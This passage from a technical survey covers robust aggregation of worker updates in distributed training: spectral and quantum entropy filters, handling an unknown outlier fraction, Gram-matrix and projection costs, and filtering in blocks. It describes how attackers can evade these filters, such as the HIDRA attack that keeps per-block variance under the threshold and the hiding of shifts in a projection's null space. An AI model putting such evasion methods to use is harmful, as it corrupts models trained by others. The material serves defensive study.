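The corrected threshold assumes that honest vectors vary equally in every direction. Anderson and Phillips tested what happens when they don't, using embeddings, which are the vectors language models use to represent words in context. They had ChatGPT write 400 sentences about fields of land and 400 about fields of study. Four models, MiniLM, T5, BERT and ALBERT, turned each occurrence of "field" into a vector with 384 to 768 entries. The land vectors served as honest data and the study vectors as outliers, which made up between 0% and 45% of 400 vectors.

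Because the variance was unknown, the data were rescaled to give each entry an average variance of 1. The filter based on the top eigenvector failed badly on all four models and did worse than the plain average even without outliers. The quantum entropy filter almost matched the average of the honest vectors when it used early halting, a rule that stops the filter once it has removed more than 2εn vectors. Without early halting, it also did much worse than the honest average. Early halting barely helped the top-eigenvector filter.

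Low effective rank is a likely reason for the failure. After the rescaling, the top eigenvalue of the honest population is d divided by the effective rank. With 400 BERT vectors of 768 entries each, the threshold is 8.3, so this eigenvalue exceeds it whenever the effective rank is below about 92. More data would not solve this problem. In a similar test with pictures of cats as honest data and pictures of dogs as outliers, the ordinary filter still failed with 5,000 vectors of 512 entries each.

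Other estimators beat the quantum entropy filter on sets of 100 word vectors with 50 or 100 entries each. On heavy-tailed synthetic data, the ordinary filter did better than both the quantum entropy filter and the average of the honest vectors. The quantum entropy filter's error was also sometimes high when the honest data formed three separate clusters. None of the tests used model updates, but the concentrated noise in some language-model gradients resembles the embeddings more than it resembles equal-variance Gaussian data, so quantum entropy scoring with early halting is the safer starting point for updates.

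### When ε is unknown

Setting ε too low is usually worse than setting it too high. An estimator designed for 5% outliers has no guarantee if there are 10%, while one designed for 20% has a valid but weaker guarantee. Anderson and Phillips varied the assumed ε from 0.01 to 0.46 while the true value was 0.2. The corrected filter hardly changed, because its threshold does not contain ε. Gradient descent and the quantum entropy filter with early halting got worse when ε was too low, but not when it was too high. The trimmed mean got worse with a high ε on two of the four data sets, because it always discards the full share of points set by ε.

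Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, give a general method for adapting to an unknown corruption level ε. It runs the estimator at several assumed levels, such as 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At each assumed level β, the estimator's error is at most a known bound f(β) if ε ≤ β. The method selects the lowest β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate at every higher level β′.

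The selected estimate's distance from the mean is at most three times the limit for the true level. Suppose that the true level is in the series, and let f be its limit. Every estimate from that level upwards is within its limit of the mean, so the true level passes the test and the selected level cannot be higher. The selected estimate is then at most 2f from the estimate at the true level, which is at most f from the mean.

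A factor of three is acceptable when the limits are small, but not when sampling error dominates them. With 100 vectors of a million entries, every limit is at least 100, so the test accepts estimates up to 200 apart. The test would accept the plain average even if an attack had moved it by 100. An operator with few updates is better off choosing a cautious upper bound on ε and keeping it.

Not knowing ε also limits how tightly an operator can bound the error afterwards. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies regions that contain the true mean with a guaranteed probability, for Gaussian data under Huber's model. If ε is known, the diameter can be of order √(d/n) + ε. If ε is known only to be at most 0.05, the best diameter is of order 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε). With a million vectors per entry and no outliers, these orders are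 0.001 and 0.27. So an estimator can be accurate even when no one can confirm it from the data. The paper also gives evidence that no fast algorithm can produce regions this small.

### When the covariance is unknown

A threshold that is too high leaves outliers in the data. The undetected shift in the mean grows with the square root of the threshold, so a threshold four times too high doubles the possible bias. The error from a threshold that is too low has no such limit, because the filter may discard nearly all the inliers. Anderson and Phillips therefore estimated the variance from all the vectors, outliers included, instead of using a robust estimate that often came out too low. Because very long outliers can inflate this estimate, Anderson and Phillips suggest discarding them first.

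If a range for the honest variance is known, the filter can be run with several thresholds. *Communication-efficient distributed eigenspace estimation with arbitrary node failures* (2022) doubles the threshold from run to run, so a range spanning a factor of 1,000 takes about ten runs. This method still requires an upper bound on ε. A clean data set similar to the honest vectors is more useful, because its covariance gives a transformation that makes the honest vectors' variance roughly equal in every direction. Dong and colleagues prepared their text and image data this way. For updates with millions of entries, a small clean sample can reveal the variance in only a few directions.

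No method can adapt to an unknown ε and an unknown covariance at once. Jain and colleagues prove this with data in which 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are another number, such as 21. The uncorrupted values might all be 0 and the rest outliers, in which case the mean is 0, or there might be no outliers, in which case the mean is 2.1. Because the data are the same in both cases, the user has to assume a limit on either the fraction of outliers or the variance of the uncorrupted values. Using a threshold assumes a limit on that variance, and stopping early assumes a limit on ε.

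### Filtering as an optimisation problem

Another method drops the threshold and looks directly for weights that minimize the top eigenvalue. No weight may exceed 1/(n − k), where k is slightly more than the number of outliers. This cap prevents the method from putting all the weight on a few vectors that lie close together.

*Regret minimization* treats the choice of weights as a repeated game. In each round, an opponent picks the direction of largest variance, and each vector incurs a loss equal to its squared distance from the weighted average along that direction. The algorithm then reduces the weights of vectors with large losses. Its regret is the amount by which its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed weights. Equal weights on the honest vectors would have a low loss in every round, because those vectors are not widely spread in any direction. The algorithm's loss in each round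 is the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, so if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, the average top eigenvalue must also become small.

*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) shows that this approach matches the error and running time of the original filter. Dong and colleagues instead let the opponent choose a spread of directions, based on the covariance matrices of all earlier rounds. They prove their guarantee for this version of quantum entropy scoring, which needs only about (log d)² rounds.

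*Gradient descent* changes the weights in the direction that lowers the top eigenvalue fastest, then adjusts them to respect the cap. The derivative of the variance along v with respect to the weight of vector x is

(v·(x − m))² − (v·m)²,

where m is the weighted average. The second term is the same for every vector, so it has no effect once the weights have to add up to 1. What remains is the filter's score. Gradient descent and the filter thus act on the same information and differ in how they turn scores into weights.

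The problem is not convex, because the variance depends on m, which changes with the weights. Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution on non-convex problems, but Cheng, Diakonikolas, Ge and Soltanolkotabi showed that any point where it stops on this one gives a good estimate of the mean. Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt later extended the result to every ε below one third and showed that it can fail when ε is one third or more.

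Oliveira and colleagues explained this threshold by comparing the problem with a convex one that depends on the unknown true mean μ. If the variance were measured around μ instead of m, the top eigenvalue would be a convex function of the weights. The filter's scores approximate the slope of this function. Let q = k/n be the fraction of weight that the cap allows the algorithm to remove. Beyond the unavoidable statistical error, the function rises at least as fast as (1 − q)/q times the squared distance between the current weighted average and the best one. The error in the slope can cancel up to twice that squared distance, so progress is certain only if (1 − q)/q exceeds 2, which means q < 1/3. Oliveira and colleagues observed the same limit in numerical experiments.

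The analysis covers four algorithms, three of which are forms of *mirror descent*, a generalisation of gradient descent that lets the user choose how to measure the size of a step. One measure leads to multiplicative updates of the weights, another gives ordinary gradient descent, and a new one uses the distance the step moves the weighted average. With the new measure, the error due to stopping early falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/T^(1/4) for the others. Reducing this error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10,000 times as many. However, each step requires solving a quadratic program with n variables, and the best setting depends on the honest variance.

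The other three algorithms need an upper bound on ε but not the variance of the honest updates. If that variance is equal in all directions, they reach the best possible order of error without knowing its size. For a general unknown covariance, only the previous section's error limit holds, which is √(d/n) + √ε in the running example. These limits include sampling error, so they do not guarantee an advantage over a filter when updates are scarce. In Anderson and Phillips's tests, gradient descent matched the corrected filter on Gaussian data but did little better than the plain average on most of the image embeddings.

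### Signs that a run has failed

The amount removed is the easiest thing to check. Down-weighting should remove a total weight of at most 2εn, the equivalent of 20 out of 100 vectors when ε = 0.1. Random removal may delete up to 4εn vectors without contradicting its guarantee, but at the same ε that is 40 out of 100, which is enough reason to reject the result. Losses beyond these limits mean that ε or the threshold is too low, or that the uncorrupted vectors vary more in some directions than the filter's assumptions allow.

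The top eigenvalue should fall as the filter removes outliers. If it levels off well above the threshold, the scores can help explain why. When a few vectors still score far higher than the rest, the outliers probably lie in many directions, and quantum entropy scoring or more rounds should help. When the scores decline smoothly, the remaining variance probably comes from the honest data, and removing more vectors will do harm. A top eigenvalue that rises from round to round is a worse sign, since in small samples it usually means the filter is removing honest vectors.

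If the filter returns the plain average, this is harmless as long as the top eigenvalue was below a sound threshold from the start. Otherwise, the removal rule has failed. In one of Anderson and Phillips's tests, a badly chosen cutoff classified every vector as an outlier, and their program then returned the plain average.

The most informative check is to run the filter before any attack, on updates from trusted workers, with the same n and ε as in real training. The filter should remove few vectors and return nearly the plain average. On the word embeddings, this check would have revealed the ordinary filter's failure even with no outliers in the data.

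## Computing time and memory

A spectral filter uses the top eigenvector of a d by d covariance matrix. For updates with a billion entries, that matrix has 10¹⁸ numbers, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. Computing them from 100 updates would take 10²⁰ multiplications. The updates have only 10¹¹ numbers and take up 200 GB, which fits on three GPUs with 80 GB each. A practical filter therefore works from the updates without forming the matrix. The counts below are for n = 100 updates with d = 1,000,000,000 entries each, and an operation means one addition or one multiplication.

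### Power iteration

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector by multiplying a trial direction by the covariance matrix again and again. Each multiplication stretches the part of the trial direction that lies along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the part along the top eigenvector outgrows the rest. The updates x₁, …, xₙ and their average m are enough to carry out the multiplication:

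1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute the position of each update along v, which is pᵢ = v·(xᵢ − m).
3. Multiply each difference xᵢ − m by its position pᵢ, add up the results and divide by n.
4. The length of this new vector is an estimate of the top eigenvalue. Rescale the vector to length 1 and return to step 2.

Steps 2 and 3 each go through the data once, with nd multiplications and nd additions. One repetition therefore takes 4nd operations, or 4 × 10¹¹. Besides the updates, the server needs to store only v and m, each the length of one update.

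The number of repetitions needed depends on how far the top eigenvalue exceeds the others. With ten outliers made of ones, the variance along their direction is about 90 million, while the honest vectors produce eigenvalues of about 10 million, so each repetition shrinks the unwanted part of v ninefold. Five repetitions typically reduce it to less than a thousandth of the whole. Without outliers, the eigenvalues are nearly equal and v does not converge to one direction. The filter still works because it only compares the variance along v with the threshold, and that variance is within about 0.1% of the top eigenvalue.

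A down-weighting filter may need 20 rounds at ε = 0.1. With five repetitions per round, these take 4 × 10¹³ operations and 200 passes through 200 GB of data. The passes are the larger problem if the data don't fit in fast memory.

### The Gram matrix

With few updates, the server can do nearly all the work on a small table. Any direction at right angles to all the differences xᵢ − m has zero variance, so the top eigenvector must be a combination of these differences. Finding it requires only the inner products between the updates. The n by n table of these inner products is the Gram matrix, and the filter uses it as follows:

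1. Compute Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ for every pair of updates.
2. Subtract from each number the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. The result is the table of inner products between the differences xᵢ − m.
3. Divide this table by n and find its top eigenvalue λ and top eigenvector u, which has n entries and length 1. λ is also the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.
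4. Give update i the score nλuᵢ², which equals its squared distance from the average along the top eigenvector.
5. Remove the updates with high scores from the table and return to step 2. Once λ is below the threshold, average the updates that remain.

The four points (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) from the first section provide a check. Their average is zero, so step 2 changes nothing. Each of the first two points has an inner product of 8 with itself and −8 with the other. For the last two points, these values are 2 and −2, and all remaining inner products are 0. After division by 4, the table has a top eigenvalue of 4 with u = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and the scores are 8, 8, 0 and 0. The eigenvalue matches the one found earlier, and the two scores of 8 are the squares of the earlier positions ±2√2.

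A filter that lowers weights works the same way. If the weights wᵢ sum to 1, the averages in step 2 become weighted averages. Step 3 multiplies each number by √(wᵢwⱼ) instead of dividing by n, and the score is λuᵢ²/wᵢ.

The first step takes n²d = 10¹³ multiplications and about as many additions. Since Gᵢⱼ = Gⱼᵢ, a program can skip half of this work. The table's 10,000 numbers fit in 80 KB. Finding its eigenvectors takes about ten million operations, so even 20 rounds take negligible time. The server reads the updates once for the table and once for the final average.

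Computing a full Gram matrix takes as much arithmetic as n/2 repetitions of power iteration, which is 50 here. It is often faster than those 50 repetitions, because GPUs are built for matrix multiplication and the updates have to pass through the processor only once. The 80 GB version of the Nvidia A100, a common GPU, can read about 2 TB per second from its memory and perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Three of them could in principle read the 200 GB of updates in 0.03 seconds and do the arithmetic in 0.02 seconds, though real programs fall short of these peak rates. If the updates first have to be copied from a server's main memory to one GPU at 25 GB per second, the transfer alone takes 8 seconds.

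The sums need more precision than the updates. The most common 16-bit format cannot represent numbers above 65,504, but the squared length of a typical update in this example is about a billion. The usual solution is to multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. If all the updates contain the same large component, the server should first subtract a reference vector, such as one of the updates, because rounding would otherwise erase the differences between updates.

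The same table supports other aggregation rules. The iterations for a geometric median need only squared distances, which are given by Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. Quantum entropy scores need all the eigenvectors of the centred table instead of only the first. Coordinate-wise medians cannot be computed from the table, because inner products do not determine the vectors' individual entries.

The number of multiplications needed to compute the table grows with the square of n. With 10,000 updates, the data take up 20 TB, the table requires 10¹⁷ multiplications, and finding its eigenvectors takes more than 10¹² operations per round. Power iteration is then the better choice unless it needs thousands of repetitions. Averaging the updates in pairs before filtering would cut the multiplications for the table to a quarter, but ten outliers among 100 updates could then spoil 10 of the 50 averages, which would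 double ε.

### Adding the tables of separate layers

An inner product is a sum over entries, so a server can compute it in parts. For (1, 2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7, 8), the first two entries contribute 17 and the last two 53, which makes 70. The same holds for the whole table. If G₁, …, G_L are the Gram matrices of a model's L layers, the Gram matrix of the complete updates is

G = G₁ + G₂ + … + G_L.

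Ten machines can therefore share the work. Each one stores a tenth of the entries of every update, or 20 GB, computes a table of 10,000 numbers from them and sends it to a coordinator. The coordinator adds up the ten tables, runs the filter and sends back 100 weights, which each machine uses to average its part of the updates. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had filtered the complete vectors, and each machine exchanges less than a megabyte with the coordinator.

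A single machine can also process the layers one after another. For a layer with 50 million parameters, 100 updates take 10 GB, so one GPU is enough. The server needs every layer again for the final average, so it has to either keep 200 GB on disk or ask the workers to resend their updates. If they resend them, a malicious worker could send a harmless update for the table and a harmful one for the average. The server can prevent this by keeping a cryptographic hash of the first version.

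### Two guarantees for random projections

Random projection reduces the dimension of the updates before filtering. The server multiplies each update by a random matrix P with k rows and d columns, where k is much smaller than d. It runs the filter on the projected vectors and applies the resulting weights to the original updates. In the simplest version, the entries of P are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, which leaves squared lengths unchanged on average.

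The number of dimensions k that a projection needs depends on what it must preserve. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) defines a projection as distance-preserving if, for any two fixed vectors, it keeps their squared distance within a factor of 1 ± η, except with a small probability δ. This takes on the order of log(1/δ)/η² dimensions, whatever d is. To cover all pairs among n updates, δ must shrink in proportion to the number of pairs, which adds a term of order log n to log(1/δ). For the 4,950 pairs among 100 updates, the standard bound for Gaussian projections implies that 331 dimensions keep all squared distances within 50% of their original values, with probability 99%.

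A filter needs more than this, because it searches over all combinations of the updates, of which there are infinitely many. Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, use a bound that covers them all. If

k ≥ (18/η²)(n + 2 ln(2/δ)),

then with probability 1 − δ the projection changes the squared length of every combination by at most a factor of 1 ± η. For 100 workers, η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, k has to be about 8,000. For a distortion of 10% it has to be about 199,000. The bound grows in proportion to n, while the one for distances grows only with log n.

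Choosing k too small inflates the top eigenvalue of the honest vectors. In the example, this eigenvalue is about 10 million before the projection, which multiplies it by about (1 + √(n/k))². The factor is 1.24 for k = 8,000 and 2.4 for k = 331, even though every pairwise distance is still within 50% of its true value at k = 331. The operator therefore has to calculate the threshold for the projected vectors, and a threshold 2.4 times as high lets through a shift about 1.5 times as large.

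### What a projection costs

A dense projection to 8,000 dimensions takes nkd multiplications, or 8 × 10¹⁴, which is 80 times as many as the Gram matrix of the full updates needs. At a distortion of 50%, Zuo and colleagues' bound requires k to be at least 72n, so a dense projection that satisfies it takes at least 72 times as many multiplications as the Gram matrix, however many workers there are. The matrix P would also take up 16 TB, unless the server generates it piece by piece from a random seed.

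Some projections take less arithmetic. In a sparse projection, most entries of P are zero and the others are all ±1 times a constant. A Hadamard projection flips the signs of random entries, mixes all the entries by a fast procedure similar to a Fourier transform, and keeps a random selection of the results. For 100 updates of a billion entries each, this takes about 30 additions per entry, or 3 × 10¹² in total. CountSketch assigns each entry to one of k sums at random, with a random sign, and takes only nd additions. It needs more dimensions, on the order of n², to preserve the variance in every direction, but it still takes hardly more arithmetic than averaging. For 100 updates, the saving over the Gram matrix makes little difference in practice, because reading the data takes at least as long as the arithmetic in either case.

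The attackers must not know P before they send their updates. Since k is much smaller than d, P maps a subspace of nearly d dimensions to zero. An attacker who knows P can displace every outlier along one direction in this subspace by the length of an honest update. The displacement vanishes in the short vectors, so the filter cannot detect it, and the average of the full updates shifts by ε√d, or about 3,200. The server should therefore choose the random seed after all the updates have arrived. Zuo and colleagues' server generates its matrix at that point and can use a new one in every round.

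### Measured speedups

Zuo and colleagues tested their projection on three image datasets with 50 workers, 10% or 30% of them malicious. They projected to 4,096 dimensions with a matrix in which one entry in eight was nonzero. The aggregation rules included the geometric median and Krum, which selects the update closest to its nearest neighbours. With the projection, Krum's computing time on the server fell from about 8 or 9 seconds to 0.07–0.24 seconds. The geometric median's time usually fell from 0.9–3 seconds to 0.1–0.3 seconds.

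In their analysis, the projection takes time of order nd, the same as reading the data. This treats the number of nonzero entries in each column of P as a constant, but with these settings it is about 512. The projection therefore takes about 25,600 additions per model parameter, whereas a Gram matrix for 50 workers takes 2,500 multiplications. So the speedup cannot come from doing less arithmetic. Even for VGG16, the largest model tested, with 138 million parameters, a GPU that performs 10¹³ operations per second could compute the Gram matrix in less than a tenth of a second. The slow versions probably compared the updates pair by pair, and a single matrix multiplication would have sped them up just as well.

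On Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the projection usually changed the accuracy of models trained with the geometric median by less than one percentage point. Bulyan selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly, then trims the values of each entry. With the projection, it lost about 5 to 8 points on Tiny ImageNet with 30% malicious workers, in every case where training converged. A projection mixes the entries and so cannot reproduce Bulyan's trimming step, which may explain the loss. Zuo and colleagues exclude coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means from their method for the same reason. They did not test a spectral filter.

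In theory, a distortion of η weakens the guarantee on the squared error by a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η), which is 3 for a distortion of 50%. Reducing k to 1,024 caused no clear decline in accuracy, although the bound guarantees nothing for 50 workers at that value. The bound may be pessimistic, or the attacks may have been too simple to exploit the distortion.

Shestakov and colleagues timed the projections themselves on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They halved the length of the updates of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. The times include expanding the shortened vector back to full length.

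| Projection | Time on the GPU | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Gaussian | 12 s | 37 TB |
| Hadamard, layer by layer | 55 ms | 181 MB |
| Fourier, layer by layer | 13 ms | 131 MB |
| Kronecker Gaussian, layer by layer | 6.5 ms | 93 MB |
| Random selection of entries | 3.8 ms | 603 MB |

The figures for the dense projection must be estimates, since no such GPU has 37 TB of memory. A layer's parameters form a matrix, which the Kronecker projection multiplies by one small random matrix on the left and another on the right. To reduce a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters to 64 by 64, it needs two random matrices with about 260,000 entries each, while a dense projection would need one with 69 billion. It takes about 65 multiplications per parameter instead of 4,096. Its guarantee covers the length of any fixed vector, but not the variance in every direction.

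Selecting entries at random is the fastest method on the GPU, and it worked well on random matrices. On real gradients, it changed inner products by an average of 20% of the product of the two gradients' lengths, compared with about 1% for the Kronecker and Hadamard projections. The squared length of a real gradient is spread unevenly over its entries, so a random selection can miss the largest ones.

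This difference also affected training. Shestakov and colleagues weight each worker by the inner product between its update and a gradient from trusted data, which lets their aggregation rule cope with a malicious majority. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with updates shortened to a tenth of their length, while 60% of the workers used false labels. The model reached 83.8% accuracy with a Gaussian projection and 83.0% with a Hadamard projection, but only 54.6% with randomly selected entries.

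In this method the workers send only the short vectors, which also saves communication. The server reconstructs each update using only its short vector, so an attacker who knows the projection cannot use it to hide a displacement. However, reconstruction adds noise, multiplying the expected squared length of an update by about 1 + d/k. This factor is 3 when the short vector is half as long as the update, but about 125,000 when an update with a billion entries is reduced to 8,000 dimensions.

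### Algorithms in nearly linear time

Theorists compare the running times of these algorithms with the time it takes to read the data, which is proportional to nd. An algorithm runs in nearly linear time if it takes no longer than this, up to logarithmic factors. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) points out that outliers in many perpendicular directions can make the original filter call power iteration up to d times, giving a running time of order nd².

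The algorithm starts from a guess ν for the mean. It searches for weights on the data points, each at most 1/((1 − ε)n), that minimise the largest weighted average squared distance from ν along any direction. Fixing ν makes this problem convex, and fast solvers exist for its particular form. If ν is close to the true mean, the minimum is low and the weights give a good estimate. If ν is far away, no permitted weights make the value low, and the solver's proof of this contains the direction in which the true mean lies. The algorithm then moves ν in that direction, which reduces its distance from the mean by a constant factor, and repeats the search.

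Dong and colleagues give the algorithm's running time as order nd/ε⁶. At ε = 0.1, the 1/ε⁶ factor makes it a million times slower than order nd. Their quantum entropy filter, which takes roughly (log d)² rounds, removes this factor.

The matrix U in the definition of these scores has d² entries, so Dong and colleagues avoid it too. They multiply on the order of log n random vectors by a polynomial in the covariance matrix that approximates the matrix exponential. Each multiplication by the covariance matrix works like one step of power iteration. The inner products of an update with the resulting vectors then give its score to within about 10%. In practice, they used a polynomial of degree 5. On synthetic vectors with 8,192 entries, the approximate scores still found outliers better than the top eigenvector alone.

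*Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (Depersin and Lecué, 2019) gives an algorithm whose running time also has no factor that is a power of ε, if a fixed probability of success, such as 90%, is enough. The algorithm divides the vectors into K groups of equal size and averages each group. It starts from the coordinate-wise median of these averages and moves towards the mean in at most about log d steps, finding each direction by solving a problem similar to that of Cheng and colleagues. It does not require the exact value of ε or the covariance of the honest vectors.

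The theorem requires at least 300 groups per outlier. There can't be more groups than vectors, so it covers at most one outlier in a sample of 300 vectors and none in a sample of 100. Its limit on the error is about 970,000 times √(total variance/n), plus a second term. Depersin and Lecué did not try to optimise these constants, but *Polynomial-Time Near-Optimal Estimation over Certain Type-2 Convex Bodies* (2025) still states the theorem with them. Dong and colleagues add that the solvers the method relies on were not yet practical in 2019.

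Nearly-linear-time algorithms have no practical advantage for 100 updates. The ordinary filter's nd² running time assumes up to d rounds, but with 100 updates and ε = 0.1 it needs at most 20. Computing the Gram matrix takes n²d multiplications, which is only 100 times nd. For updates with a billion entries, the (log d)² factor in the nearly-linear-time algorithms is already about 430 with natural logarithms, before counting the work within each round. These algorithms become attractive when n is also large.

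### Memory when the vectors are many

When there are at least as many vectors as entries per vector, d, storing the data means keeping at least d² numbers, and memory can be a tighter limit than running time. In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) developed a filter that reads each vector once and then discards it. The filter uses memory of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

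The algorithm stores the filters instead of the vectors. A simple filter consists of a direction v and a cutoff t, which together take d + 1 numbers. When a new vector arrives, the algorithm ignores it if it fails any of the filters found so far. The algorithm computes the next filter from the vectors that pass, which behave like draws from a cleaner population. Since an ordinary filter may need d rounds, and so d stored directions, the method only works with a filter that finishes after a few rounds.

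The algorithm needs far more vectors than a filter that stores its data, because each stage needs fresh ones. For bounded covariance, it requires on the order of d²/ε vectors. With a million entries per vector and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹³ vectors, compared with about 10 million for the filter. The analysis also assumes that the adversary chooses the corrupted distribution before the vectors are drawn. The method suits long streams of short vectors, such as sensor readings. A training server with 100 updates needs less memory if it stores them.

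### Comparison with a median and a training step

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), which gives a convenient unit for measuring the computation needed for aggregation. The table shows this computation for 100 updates with a billion entries each, counting both multiplications and additions.

| Procedure | Operations | Training tokens at equal cost |
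|---|---|---|
| Average | 10¹¹ | 17 |
| Coordinate-wise median, by sorting | 5 × 10¹¹ | 90 |
| Power iteration, 5 repetitions | 2 × 10¹² | 330 |
| Hadamard projection | 3 × 10¹² | 500 |
| Gram matrix | 2 × 10¹³ | 3,300 |
| Power iteration, 20 rounds of 5 repetitions | 4 × 10¹³ | 6,700 |
| Dense projection to 8,000 dimensions | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 270,000 |

Computing the Gram matrix for n workers takes as much arithmetic as training on n²/3 tokens, regardless of the model's size. If each of 100 workers computes its update from 100,000 tokens, the matrix takes about 3% of one worker's arithmetic, or 0.03% of the total for all workers. With 1,000 workers, it would take as much arithmetic as three or four of them.

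Computing the Gram matrix takes about 40 times as many operations as computing the median, but the difference in time can be much smaller. GPUs perform the comparisons in sorting far more slowly than the multiplications in a matrix product, and both procedures have to read the same 200 GB.

Coordinate-wise medians and spectral filters both need considerably more memory and communication than plain averaging. To compute an average, a server can add each update to a running total and delete it, so it never stores more than a few gigabytes. Machines in the network can also add up the updates along the way, so no server has to receive them all. A median needs all 100 values of an entry in one place, and a Gram matrix needs the corresponding parts of all 100 updates. Receiving 200 GB over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, far longer than the arithmetic of either method.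 An operator who already collects all the updates for a coordinate-wise median can therefore switch to a spectral filter with little extra time or memory.

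## Filtering in blocks and filtering the whole vector

With 100 updates, a server can filter whole vectors using their Gram matrix. But programs that apply spectral filters to distributed training have usually cut each update into blocks of about 1,000 entries and filtered each block separately.

### Why the blocks have 1,000 entries

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) attributes filtering in blocks to the time needed to process the covariance matrix. A filter that forms this matrix and computes its eigenvectors exactly takes time proportional to d³, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The paper estimates about 150 seconds for 10,000 entries on one processor core. At that rate, one round of filtering would take nearly five years for a million entries. Splitting them into a thousand blocks of 1,000 would reduce the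 time to 150 seconds, or 0.15 seconds per block.

Zhu and colleagues' program therefore filters the first 1,000 entries of all the updates, then the next 1,000, and so on. It joins the resulting averages into one vector. Filtering slows down quickly as the blocks get larger. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) reports 35 seconds per training round with blocks of 1,000 entries, 112 seconds with 3,000 and 263 seconds with 5,000.

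These computational demands come from the choice of matrix. The covariance matrix of one block has a million numbers, whereas the Gram matrix of 100 complete updates has 10,000. When there are fewer updates than entries in a block, splitting the vectors makes the eigenvalue problem larger than necessary.

### Adding up the bias of the blocks

Every filter lets some bias through, and an attacker can introduce that much bias in every block at once. If each of c blocks has a bias of b, the squared biases add up to cb², so the whole vector has a bias of b√c. With a fixed block size, c is proportional to d, so the bias again grows with √d.

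In the running example, a million entries make 1,000 blocks. Suppose there is plenty of data and the threshold in each block is 2, which lets through a shift of 0.35. The total bias is then 0.35 × √1,000, or about 11. A filter on the whole vector would have caught this attack easily, because the shifts in the separate blocks combine into one large shift. The variance along that shift is about 1,100, compared with 2 in each block.

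A bias of 11 is still far below the coordinate-wise median's 140. Filtering in blocks makes the bias grow with dimension again, but from a much lower level.

With few updates, the blocks do less harm, because the top eigenvalue of a small sample is already large. If the threshold equals the honest vectors' top eigenvalue, a filter on blocks of m entries tolerates a bias of about

√(εd) · (1/√n + 1/√m),

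and setting m = d gives the limit for the whole vector. The table uses ε = 0.1, d = 1,000,000 and Gaussian honest vectors, with the leading constant again set to 1.

| n | Sampling error | Bias, whole vector | Bias, blocks of 1,000 | Bias, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 32 | 42 | 140 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.5 | 13 | 140 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 10 | 140 |

With 100 updates, filtering in blocks instead of filtering the whole vector raises the total error only from about 105 to 108. With 10,000 updates it raises the error from 10.6 to 16.5, and with 100 million from 0.36 to 10.

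### An attack on block filters

Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HIDRA, that exploits this weakness. Its principle is to keep the variance in every block just below the filter's threshold, so that the filter has no reason to remove anything. They prove that with a threshold ξ, honest variance σ² and c blocks, the bias is at least about

√(εc) · √((ξ − σ²)/(ε + (1 − ε)²)).

Earlier work recommends thresholds between √20 and 9 times the honest variance. In the running example with plenty of data, the two ends of this range give biases of 20 and 30. Choudhary and colleagues state the bound as order √(εd), the same order as the median's, but this treats the block size as a constant and leaves out a factor of √1,000.

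They tested the attack on small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, using blocks of 1,000 entries. The workers' data came from the same distribution. The measured bias closely followed the formula and grew with √d. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost under a standard filter. In the last column, the attacker saw only the updates of the workers it controlled.

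| Dataset | Parameters | Loss, attacker sees all updates | Loss, attacker sees its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

HIDRA cut accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Earlier attacks had little effect because the filter removed their outliers. A filter based on regret minimisation lost just as much accuracy to HIDRA on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and was too slow to run on CIFAR-10. With only 5% of the workers malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST still fell by 74 points.

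Part of the damage may come from using one threshold for all blocks. The program derived it from an upper bound on the variance in any block, so where the honest data varied less, the attacker could add more variance before reaching the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues reply that an attacker would adapt to separate thresholds. That is true, but the attacker would also gain less if the thresholds were tighter.

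The experiments did not include a filter on the whole vector. With 100 updates whose variance is the same in every direction, the formula above suggests that such a filter would still allow about three quarters of the bias. Choudhary and colleagues also say that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a defence built to recognise it could detect it.

### Whether the bottleneck is fundamental

Choudhary and colleagues argue that better programming cannot remove the need for blocks, because any accurate aggregation rule can be used to find a top eigenvector. Their proof adds two equal groups of outliers to honest Gaussian vectors. The groups lie in perpendicular directions from the mean, at the same distance from it as the honest vectors. The top eigenvector then points roughly from one group to the other.

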